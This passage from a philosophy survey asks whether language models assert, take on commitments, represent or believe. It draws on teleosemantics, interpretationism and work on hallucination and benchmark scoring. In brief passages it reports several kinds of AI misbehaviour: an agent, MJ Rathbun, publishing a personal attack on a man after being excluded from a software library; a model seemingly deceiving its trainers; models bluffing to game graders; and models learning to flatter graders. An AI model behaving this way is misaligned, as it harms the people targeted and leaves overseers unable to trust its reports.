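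Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, collect the reasons for thinking that chatbots assert things. People use chatbots because their outputs are informative often enough. The outputs also seem to come in different modes, and users complain about falsehoods in answers but not in stories they asked for. Chatbots also defend, explain and retract what they have said, as people expect of anyone who makes a claim.

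Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world. But they hold that only something that others can sanction is able to assert. According to Williams and Bayne, they set three conditions for this:

- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

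People keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and reward training may make a model sensitive to their assessments. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that losing credibility is bad for a model, since it would probably be bad only if the model were conscious or cared about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it.

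Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also can't explain its readings, defend them or switch to telling a story, and that if it could, it would look less clearly incapable of assertion. They call chatbots *proto-asserters*, comparing them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did that day. The term makes sense for toddlers, who become speakers gradually, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on what a chatbot says, because she wants to know whether anyone is obliged to give her a reason for it.

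### Tiehen's causal argument

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues from what speakers must understand about their hearers:

1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistics alone.
2. Language models learn from statistics alone.
3. To understand minds is to understand causes, such as how beliefs and desires lead to action.
4. So language models don't understand minds.
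5. Performing a speech act requires an intention about a hearer's mind.
6. So language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This fits the hypothesis that prayer brings rain equally as well as the hypothesis that drought leads people to pray and also tends to end in rain.

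The second premise looks doubtful. Unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, a model's training text includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of what causes what. In reward training, the model also learns from the results of its own outputs. Tiehen largely takes Pearl's view for granted to explore what follows from it.

He also gives no argument for the fifth premise, which comes from Grice's tradition. A commitment theorist can reject it, and so can Searle, whose diarist means what she writes without intending to affect a reader. So the argument shows at most that models can't assert in one demanding sense.

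Tiehen has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding minds. In one study he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order attitudes (what one person believes that another wants a third to imagine, and so on), against 82% for people. He suggests that the model has learned how words such as "believes" go together, not how beliefs work. If it understood minds, he argues, it would constantly use that understanding to plead, bargain, threaten and lie. His view is therefore testable, and he concedes that regular deception would be strong evidence against it. He mentions experiments from 2024 in which a model seemed to deceive its trainers. Most of the evidence he considers dates from 2023 and 2024, before models commonly worked as agents pursuing goals.

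### Responding to norms and answering for oneself

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) accepts that models take part in linguistic practice but denies that they are responsible participants. A system is *norm-sensitive* if it adjusts its behaviour to norms. It is *norm-responsible* only if it recognises that the norms bind it and takes responsibility for its claims. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user tells it that the capital is Canberra. The model apologises and gives the right answer, but it may say "Sydney" again in a new conversation. On Leighton's view, the model has adjusted its behaviour without accepting the error as its own.

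A model with a memory might retrieve the earlier correction. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement isn't the same as being bound by it. A model may reason its way to one verdict on a dilemma and to the opposite one when the dilemma is reworded, without any pressure to reconcile them. A responsible speaker would explain why the cases differ or admit she had changed her mind.

The new conversation is weaker evidence than Leighton suggests, since a man who makes a promise and then loses his memory still made it. Leighton also argues from the claim that a model only produces probable continuations, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The contradictory verdicts are better evidence, but they also suggest that ownership could come in degrees, because a system might get better at reconciling its claims across conversations. Leighton denies this and holds that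 the difference is one of kind, which better training won't remove. But if ownership requires self-consciousness as well as consistency, the dispute is again about what Searle thought machines lacked.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* takes a stricter view, on which a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" makes no commitment that it is prepared to defend, so it can't lie. Any responsibility for the claim lies with the person who operates the model and interprets its output. Reward training doesn't change this, because the system can't ask whether a reward is a good reason for anything. This argument, like Hofweber and colleagues' similar point about evidence, fits training better than conversation, where a model can dispute a user's objection and give reasons for doing so.

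The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, in joint work, gives a different explanation of what models lack. People predict what others will think and do, but they also regard thoughts and actions as correct or incorrect, and regulate themselves and one another accordingly. According to this argument, models lack such normative attitudes, though there is no technical obstacle to building them in. Developers haven't done so because a system with them would have a claim to something like the status of a person, and its owners want to use it as a tool.

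It is hard to show that there is no technical obstacle until someone builds such a system. Still, the explanation fits Brandom's theory well. If commitments exist because people hold one another to them, then whether a machine can take on commitments depends partly on how people are willing to treat it, and examining its weights could not settle the question.

### Whether defending and retracting claims is enough

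In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's falsehoods were bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argued that ChatGPT was designed to produce convincing text and was indifferent to truth.

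The charge that language models produce bullshit fits an earlier stage of the technology, since developers now often reward models for answers that pass an automatic check, and many models can look up sources. It was also an odd charge to bring against something that asserts nothing. Nobody accuses a parrot of bullshit, because carelessness about truth is a fault only in a speaker who ought to care about it.

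Those who think models can take on commitments can offer a simpler test based on behavior. People can't observe a colleague's commitment to her claims directly, so they infer it when she defends them against challenges, corrects them when she finds an error and retracts them when she can't support them. On this view, a model that does all this is committed to its claims, because commitment is nothing more than behaving this way.

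This reply is right to resist the demand for a hidden inner act, but apologising and backing down aren't enough to show commitment. *Beyond bullshit* describes a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it gave "the other day" had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot apologised and said it wanted to put things right, although the user hadn't even said what the question was. A polite shop assistant might say the same, so the apology was appropriate, but it didn't depend on Copilot's having claimed anything. Someone who takes back whatever a listener dislikes isn't standing by her claims either. To show commitment, a model would have to retract claims in response to good objections and keep to them in response to bad ones, consistently across conversations. Models can come close to that standard or fall far short of it, but it still leaves out the penalty that Schlangen considers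 essential, as do Butlin and Viebahn.

### Who answers for a model's mistake

So far, courts have held companies liable for their chatbots' false statements. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which held a medical practice liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

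These decisions don't show that the chatbots asserted nothing, since companies are also held liable for what their employees say, and employees make assertions. But the decisions fit the idea of *proxy assertion*, in which a machine speaks for somebody else. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who compares such a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for her request. Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to speak on its behalf, but when a general-purpose chatbot gets a date in Spanish history wrong, nobody chose the sentence or agreed to take responsibility for it.

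*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects to proxies for another reason. Commitments in conversation hold between the people talking, so a user who asks "Why did you say that?" is asking the chatbot, not the company that owns it. This describes how people talk to chatbots, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can take on the commitment they attribute to it.

The difficulty grows when a model acts with little supervision. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the German research institute HIIG, describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that was excluded from contributing to a software library and then published an attack on a man named Shambaugh. The agent had gathered public information about him and portrayed him as insecure and afraid of competition. HIIG observes that such agents can't be held accountable while they lack legal personhood. Leighton would divide the responsibility among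 the developers who train a system, the organisations that deploy it and the users who rely on it. In the later version of *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) also warns that people who mistake norm-sensitivity for responsibility may let companies escape blame.

Dividing the blame settles who is liable, but a reader may also need someone who can give reasons for a claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how readers use claims that go beyond their grounds as premises, so that their own conclusions are poorly supported too, and nobody holds the original speaker to account. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes uses a system should assert something only if it can supply a certificate of its entitlement to do so, which people can then challenge. A doctor or a judge could examine the certificate. In Brandom's terms, it would supply the entitlement, but a person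 or an institution would still have to take on the commitment.

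## The view that standards come from selected functions

A frog that snaps at a lead pellet rolled past by an experimenter seems to have made a mistake, even though it doesn't give or ask for reasons and nobody can hold it to account. *Teleosemantics* explains such errors by the history of selection, without relying on a mind or a rule. On this view, a state misrepresents when it fails to do what states of its kind were selected to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* states the view more cautiously, saying that content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use a representation.

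The view appeals to history because a state's present causes can't explain how it could be wrong. If the frog's state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about both flies and pellets, so it would never be wrong. *Teleological Functionalism* describes the proposed solution as an analogy between misrepresenting and malfunctioning, in which a state is about what should have caused it, even if something else did. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Likewise, the frog's state still has the function of catching food when it sends the tongue after a pellet.

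### Producers and consumers

Millikan worked out this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). For her, a thing's proper function is an effect that earlier things of its kind had and that helps explain why the kind still exists. Thumping isn't a heart's function, because thumping didn't keep animals alive. A thing doesn't have to perform its function often. Most sperm never reach an egg, though reaching one is their function.

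Millikan holds that a representation stands between a mechanism that produces it and a mechanism that uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. A honeybee that has found nectar does a dance in the hive that varies with the direction and distance of the flowers. The bees that follow the dance are its consumers. Their flights have fed hives only when there were flowers where the dance directed them, so the dance represents flowers at that place. If a farmer has since mown the field, the dance is false, even though no bee needs any idea of truth.

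The dance also sends the bees somewhere, so it can fail in a second way if the wind blows them off course. It therefore has both directions of fit, and Millikan can explain each without Searle's comparison to a shoe. The dance is supposed to match the field because dances that did so fed hives. The bees' flight is supposed to match the dance because dances fed hives by producing flights that matched them. Philosophers have developed this kind of account mainly for states like beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledges, so it offers less help with intentions.

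To indicate the location of a newly sown field, a bee can perform a dance that no bee has performed before. Millikan argues that the dancing mechanism has the function of producing dances that vary with the location of food, and that each new dance gets its own function from this general one. In the same way, human brains could have the function of forming true beliefs about capital cities, although they evolved before capital cities existed.

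### Bacteria that steer by magnets

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske asked exactly what such states represent. He discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water containing enough oxygen to kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, or misdirects it with a bar magnet, it swims up into the oxygen-rich water and dies.

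The magnet misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water if its function is to indicate that direction. But if its function is only to indicate the direction of the field around it, it did so correctly, since it lined up with the field as it always does, and the bacterium was in the wrong place. Selection favoured these magnets because following the field led to safe water, so the history seems to fit both descriptions of their function. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this indeterminacy as the main objection to theories of this kind.

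Millikan settles the question by looking at the consumer, the system that uses the representation. The parts that propel the bacterium can keep it alive only if the magnet points towards oxygen-free water, and magnetism itself does not help them do this. So the magnet represents oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet causes an error. Karen Neander looks instead at the producer, the system that forms the representation. She argues that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system responds to. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet sees correctly, even though the pellet is not food.

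Dretske doubted that such simple creatures could misrepresent anything. He thought error requires an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. The animal's internal state then doesn't depend on any fixed set of signals, and only the thing detected stays constant.

### From the coin machine to human beings

In 1987 Dennett returned to the vending machine that moves to Panama and argued that human thoughts have no more original intentionality than its states do. Like Millikan, he thinks that selection determines what such states mean. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picks the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the machine arrives by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody notices what the machine can do and puts it to use. Fodor told Dennett that such examples were irrelevant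 because he agreed with Searle that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet where another species looks like horses, and Jones sees one of these animals. Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about whether he mistakenly believes that it is a horse or correctly identifies it as the other animal, even if nobody can discover that fact. Dennett doubts that there is any deeper fact about Jones than about the machine.

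Dennett supports this with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Nobody's descendants will look after a capsule for that long, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make its own plans in situations its designer never foresaw. On Searle's view, its states would still have only derived intentionality, since it exists to serve someone else's purposes. Dennett argues that natural selection built human bodies in ways that preserve genes, so if being built for an end makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too, from natural selection.

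Searle can answer that the sleeper has purposes and natural selection has none, so there is no mind from which our intentionality could derive. Dennett agrees that selection understands nothing, and in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* he credits Darwin with showing how such a process unites the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose. But then "derived" no longer means what it did for the signpost, whose meaning depends on people interpreting it. Dennett's story works better as a defence of the robot. If human states can be about things even though an unthinking process shaped people to preserve genes, the robot's origin can't by itself show that its states aren't about anything.

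### Whether nature contains functions

Searle also attacked the notion of function on which this approach depends. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) he argued that nature contains causes but no functions. Hearts pump blood, which keeps animals alive, but calling pumping the heart's *function* adds the judgment that staying alive is good. People who cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises would say that the heart was for thumping, and would prefer a noisy one. On Searle's view, functions depend on observers' interests and intentionality does not, so functions can't explain intentionality.

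But Millikan's definition doesn't mention what anyone values. It makes a heart's function depend on which effects of earlier hearts explain why there are hearts now. That is a historical question, and people who value the thumping would have to answer it the same way as everyone else. Searle's example shows that people also use "function" in another sense, but not that Millikan's sense depends on what people value.

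His better reply is that a history of this kind is only a series of events, and nothing in it makes a departure from the pattern *wrong*. This objection succeeds if being wrong means violating an "ought". But function theorists can settle for a standard of correctness that a state can meet or fail without anyone being under an obligation, as Neander's term *descriptive normativity* suggests. If belief requires a genuine "ought", selection does not supply it.

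Relying on history also has an odd consequence. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of him. This *swampman* would say that Madrid is the capital of Spain and would take the right train to get there. But no process of selection or learning produced its states, so according to the theory they aren't about Madrid or anything else. Many philosophers consider this a refutation. Millikan accepts the consequence. Her theory is about what representations are in the actual world, and she thinks intuitions about miraculous creatures are a poor guide to that.

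On this view, if an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model, it would give the same answers, but none of its states would be about anything until training or use gave them a function. If the view is right, no test of a model's answers can establish what they are about unless we also know how the model came to give them.

### The vector grounding problem

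In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply teleosemantics to language models. They ask whether a model's vectors, the long lists of numbers that stand for words inside it, can be about anything outside language. They start from Bender and Koller's story of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

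Linking one representation to another doesn't solve the problem. If a model connects the word "coconut" with an image of one, something still has to make the image about coconuts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, sets two conditions for a genuine link to the world:

- The state carries information about something in the world, through a suitable chain of causes.
- A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

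Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can satisfy the requirement about information because the people who wrote it interacted with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because others have told them about it. Models are a further step in passing on such information. This partly answers the octopus story, since the castaways' messages about coconuts carry information about coconuts. It leaves open whether the octopus has any state whose function is to carry that information.

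They rely mainly on later training for that function, as Hofweber and colleagues do. Rewarding accuracy preserves internal states that help the model get the facts right. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed to do what training preserved it for. Teleosemantics requires this kind of failure for misrepresentation. Grindrod, who uses Millikan's theory to explain the meaning of a model's words, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could make this difference. But a minor stage can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little to the model's abilities.

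This theory also gives a different answer to Wright's example of the phone and the apple. In a 2026 Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a link to the world. Suppose engineers connect a finished model to a robot and use it to turn requests into commands. Nothing selects the model's states for their effects on the robot's success, so the body adds no new content. But when developers train the system on images, movements and their results together, as they now do with some robots, some internal states persist because they help the robot succeed, so the body does add content.

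Training can plausibly count as selection even though an algorithm adjusts a single network and nothing reproduces or dies. Dretske allowed that learning within one lifetime can give a state a function, provided that the state persists because of what it does. Reward training fits this description well, since it strengthens whatever in the model produced the good answers. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, call training a very fast form of evolution, but teleosemantics doesn't depend on that loose comparison.

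### What training selects for

Even if training gives functions to a model's states, those functions need not concern truth. In the first stage of training, the algorithm rewards matching the text. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could supply. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it can produce a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

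Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how predicting text well differs from being right. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They prove that such errors will arise even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text badly. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a good predictor with too little information spreads its probability over many plausible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

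Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may still select for tracking the world in limited domains. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game, for example, does better if it keeps track of the board. But a birthday that appears only once in the training text follows no pattern that would help the model predict it.

Later training could correct these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage them. Suppose a 100-question test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Two models can each answer 60 questions correctly. If one guesses at the other 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time, it can expect 64 points and 36 false answers, while the model that says "I don't know" gets 60 points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for saying "I don't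 know".

They propose announcing a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* can then expect this score if it answers:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2 points, so the model should respond "I don't know". The guessing model above would now have an expected total of 64 − 36 × 3, or −44 points, while the other would still have 60.

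The original scoring may encourage bluffing, but it also selects for truth. A true answer scores more than a false one under both schemes, so both favour whatever in the model picks out the right date. The penalty for false answers changes when it is worth answering. Without it, a false answer scores no worse than no answer. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is in a similar position, because running takes little energy and a fox could kill it. Its alarm is usually false, yet Millikan would still say that the alarm represents a predator.

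Dretske's problem about the bacteria arises here too. The guessing model's state might represent that Kalai was born on 1 January, or only that 1 January is the best bet, which could be true even if the date is wrong. Millikan's approach supports the first reading, since guesses earned points only when the date was right. But if wrong answers aren't penalized, a model can do well just by finding the most likely answer. Penalties require it to also register how likely that answer is to be right, and to hold back when the chance is too low. Scoring with penalties therefore selects for something more like belief than like guessing. However, benchmarks can shape a model's functions only to the extent that developers train models to do well on them.

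A further difficulty is that human graders reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and graders that are themselves language models can mark a bluff as correct, as Kalai and colleagues note. These problems don't show that training selects only for pleasing a grader. The bacteria's magnets persisted only because bacteria survived, but nobody thinks the magnets represent survival. On Millikan's account, they represent the condition that explains why the bacteria survived, which is that there was safe water in the direction the magnets pointed.

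In training, graders' approval plays the role that survival plays in natural selection. If graders approve the answer "Canberra" because they know the capital of Australia, then the fact about Canberra helps explain their approval, and the model's state can be about that fact. If they approve an answer because they share a misconception, the resulting state may track only what people will accept. One model could have states of both kinds, so there may be no single answer to whether the model aims at truth. In experiments on models that seek reward, researchers try to distinguish these aims by using cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

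### Whose standard it is

Critics argue that even if training makes truth the standard for some of a model's states, that standard belongs to the people who set the rewards. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, argues that meaning enters a model only from outside, through the people who write its training text, set its targets and interpret its outputs. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, compares a model to an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune so that its internal states guide it successfully. In both cases, people judge the success.

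But the origin of a standard doesn't settle whose standard it is. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, which helps explain why the dogs are so good at noticing a stray. If a dog takes a white rock for a sheep, the dog has made the mistake, not the shepherd. The critics can point out that dogs had eyes and lives of their own long before anyone bred them, whereas a model has only the history that people gave it. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this complete dependence on humans a substantial difference from biological cases. But the difference concerns how the model's states acquired their content, and the critics still need to argue that those states have no content of their own.

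Training also differs from the coin machine, whose owners can change what counts as a mistake just by changing their minds. Developers choose rewards, but they usually don't know which internal states the rewards will favour. If a model learns to flatter its graders, some of its states may acquire the function of detecting what a grader wants to hear. The developers didn't assign that function, since they never intended it and would remove it if they could.

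This defence allows many things to have content. If the controller's states also persist because of what they do, they may have some content too, and Searle would regard that as a reason to reject the theory. Function theorists can accept the result, because they already attribute content to the magnet in a bacterium without thinking that bacteria believe anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise deny that a system has a mind just because it has states with content. They add that a model's contents may not match human concepts, since its training differs so much from a human life. A state that researchers label "Madrid" might therefore be about something that helped the model earn rewards but that no human language has a word for.

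## The view that having beliefs is being well interpreted as having them

Interpretationists start from behaviour, whereas function theorists look at a state's history to find out what it is about, so for function theorists good answers alone can't show that a model believes anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Very simple creatures could meet this condition, which requires neither consciousness nor any particular kind of internal state. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a bold form of the view in both Dennett and Davidson. He imagines an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who judges what people believe and desire. On the bold form, a person has exactly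 the beliefs that the interpreter's best judgements attribute to them.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, people use the laws of physics to predict, for example, that a dropped alarm clock will fall. From the *design stance*, they assume that the clock will work as its makers designed it, and predict that it will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, they treat a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. Then they predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A woman playing chess against a computer can't trace the currents in its chips, but she can predict that it will take her undefended queen, because that is its best move.

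For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and other methods would miss a real pattern. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern in the stock market.

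Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that, for Dennett, a real pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A group of cells called a glider keeps its shape as it crosses the grid, so someone who tracks the glider can predict where it will be without calculating what every cell does. Dennett holds that beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour.

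### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson reached a similar view by asking how someone could interpret speakers of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances. But she can't work out what they believe without knowing what their words mean, or the reverse. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which requires her to assume that the speakers are largely right about the world and largely coherent.

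We also use charity to interpret people who share our language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend says "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he has probably seen where the mast is and uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

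Davidson thinks that without charity there would be nothing to interpret, so he doesn't recommend it merely as a kindness. If an interpreter reports that a man believes Madrid is a small fish, has no streets and lives in the Pacific, she has no reason left to say that his beliefs are about Madrid. A person can be wrong about a city only if enough of his other beliefs are true for the mistake to be about that city.

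### A model that books a train

Suppose a woman in Seville gives a language model access to a booking service, tells it that she has to be at the Spanish culture ministry by noon on Thursday, and asks it to buy her a ticket. An interpreter attributes to the model the belief that the ministry is in Madrid and the desire to get the woman there by noon. On that basis, the interpreter predicts that the model will search for Thursday morning trains to Madrid, reject one that arrives at ten past twelve, and look for an earlier train if the eight o'clock is full. If the woman adds that the meeting has moved to Barcelona, the interpreter predicts a different search. The model could carry out each step with many sequences of words and commands, just as the stockbroker could have placed his order in many ways.

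In principle, someone could predict all this by doing the model's arithmetic, but that would amount to running the model. Saying that the model generates likely text doesn't help much either. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that such explanations fit any output, so people can apply them only afterwards, not to predict what a model will do. They also see no obvious conflict between these explanations and ones that cite beliefs, for models any more than for people.

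Suppose the railway has withdrawn the eight o'clock train, but the booking service still lists it and the model tries to book it. The interpreter attributes to the model the false belief that the train will run, because an agent relying on that list ought to believe this, and the belief explains what the model did. If the model instead writes that the ministry is in Madrid and books a ticket to Málaga, she might call it a slip, since people also click on the wrong line. But if such mismatches were common, attributing the belief about Madrid would no longer help her predict anything, and on this view the model wouldn't have the belief.

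Norms therefore constrain which beliefs an interpreter may attribute to a model, but the model doesn't have to know, accept or obey any rule about truth. Similarly, a translator rejects a dictionary that makes every speaker talk nonsense, without assuming that the speakers have committed themselves to making sense. This weakens Hernandez Flowerman's argument that the structure of models keeps them from having beliefs. Even if truth is constitutive of belief, an interpretationist can say that a model only has to be right and coherent often enough to be well interpreted as having beliefs.

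A normativist will object that interpretationism explains when to call something a believer but not why a false belief is a defect. Interpretationists can answer that a false belief falls short of what a rational and fully informed agent would believe in the same position. That standard of correctness doesn't give the model a reason to care about meeting it, but Papineau would say the same of human believers.

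### What a chatbot wants, and what it quasi-believes

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the theory to desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). On an interpretationist view, knowing what developers trained the system to do isn't enough to tell what it wants. It might want to produce likely text, to please its user or to help her. These desires often lead to the same reply, so an interpreter needs cases where the replies would differ. If the woman in Seville is sure that the journey takes an hour, a chatbot that wanted only to please her might agree, whereas one that wanted to help would correct her.

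Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the interpretationist's test to define *quasi-beliefs*, but doesn't claim that passing it amounts to having beliefs. On his definition, a system quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. He defines *quasi-desires* the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. Searle could therefore agree that a model quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital and still deny that it believes anything.

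The term leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and even whether they are mental states. Congdon complains that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, could count as quasi-desiring to learn about its user. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. He is right that the term can't settle this, but Chalmers introduced it so that people could discuss models without settling it first. An engineer can report that a model quasi-believes a withdrawn train is still running, and her colleagues can fix the problem without agreeing on a theory of mind. People may come to read "quasi" as "not real", though, which the definition doesn't support.

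### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with an observation: if someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells her. They then reason from one mental feature to the next:

- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
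- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has goals.

Although this sounds like interpretationism, Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as *evidence* of mental states and don't claim that having such states consists in behaving in a certain way. They think this protects them from cases like the Chinese room. A detective who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife can reasonably suspect him, even though he might be innocent. Likewise, a sceptic has to identify something that minds need and show that models lack it.

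Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put the success rate well above 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. But until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was human, so this record is little evidence of how well people would judge a system trained on human writing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA didn't fool people for long, while the impression that ChatGPT understands has lasted through billions of exchanges. This shows that ChatGPT is much more capable than ELIZA, but not that it has every state on their list.

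They have a better argument against someone who accepts that a model answers questions but denies that it knows anything. They imagine that Adam asks the model Claude for the capital of Spain. Adam agrees that Claude answered correctly but won't say that it knows the answer. He has trouble explaining why it keeps getting such questions right and why he should ask it again. He could say that the network has stored the information, but he would then have to explain how using stored information to answer a wide range of questions differs from knowing the answers.

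### Undemanding mental states

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious position, which they call *modest inflationism*. They think people's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, though other evidence can defeat it. They accept this for states that can plausibly be understood in undemanding terms, such as belief, desire and knowledge, but urge more caution about demanding ones such as consciousness. Their position is compatible with interpretationism but doesn't depend on it. On one undemanding account, which they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role.

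The training text gives them a reason for treating belief and consciousness differently. It is full of people's descriptions of their experiences, which may completely explain why a model produces such descriptions, whether or not it has experiences. The text is also full of reasoning, but learning to reproduce that reasoning doesn't rule out being able to reason. To predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to learn to reason.

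Grzankowski and colleagues admit that Fodor's account may leave out much of what human belief involves. But they say it still describes a genuine, simpler kind of mental state, and that a model meeting its conditions would have beliefs in that sense. Searle would object to calling such a state mental if the system could never be conscious. The two sides could agree about what the state does and what it carries information about, and disagree only about whether belief also requires consciousness.

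### Whether belief is in the eye of the beholder

Searle objects that interpretationists make having a mind depend on the observer, as if calling a lawn thirsty could give it a desire. If beliefs existed only because someone interpreted a thing as having them, the interpreter's own beliefs would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

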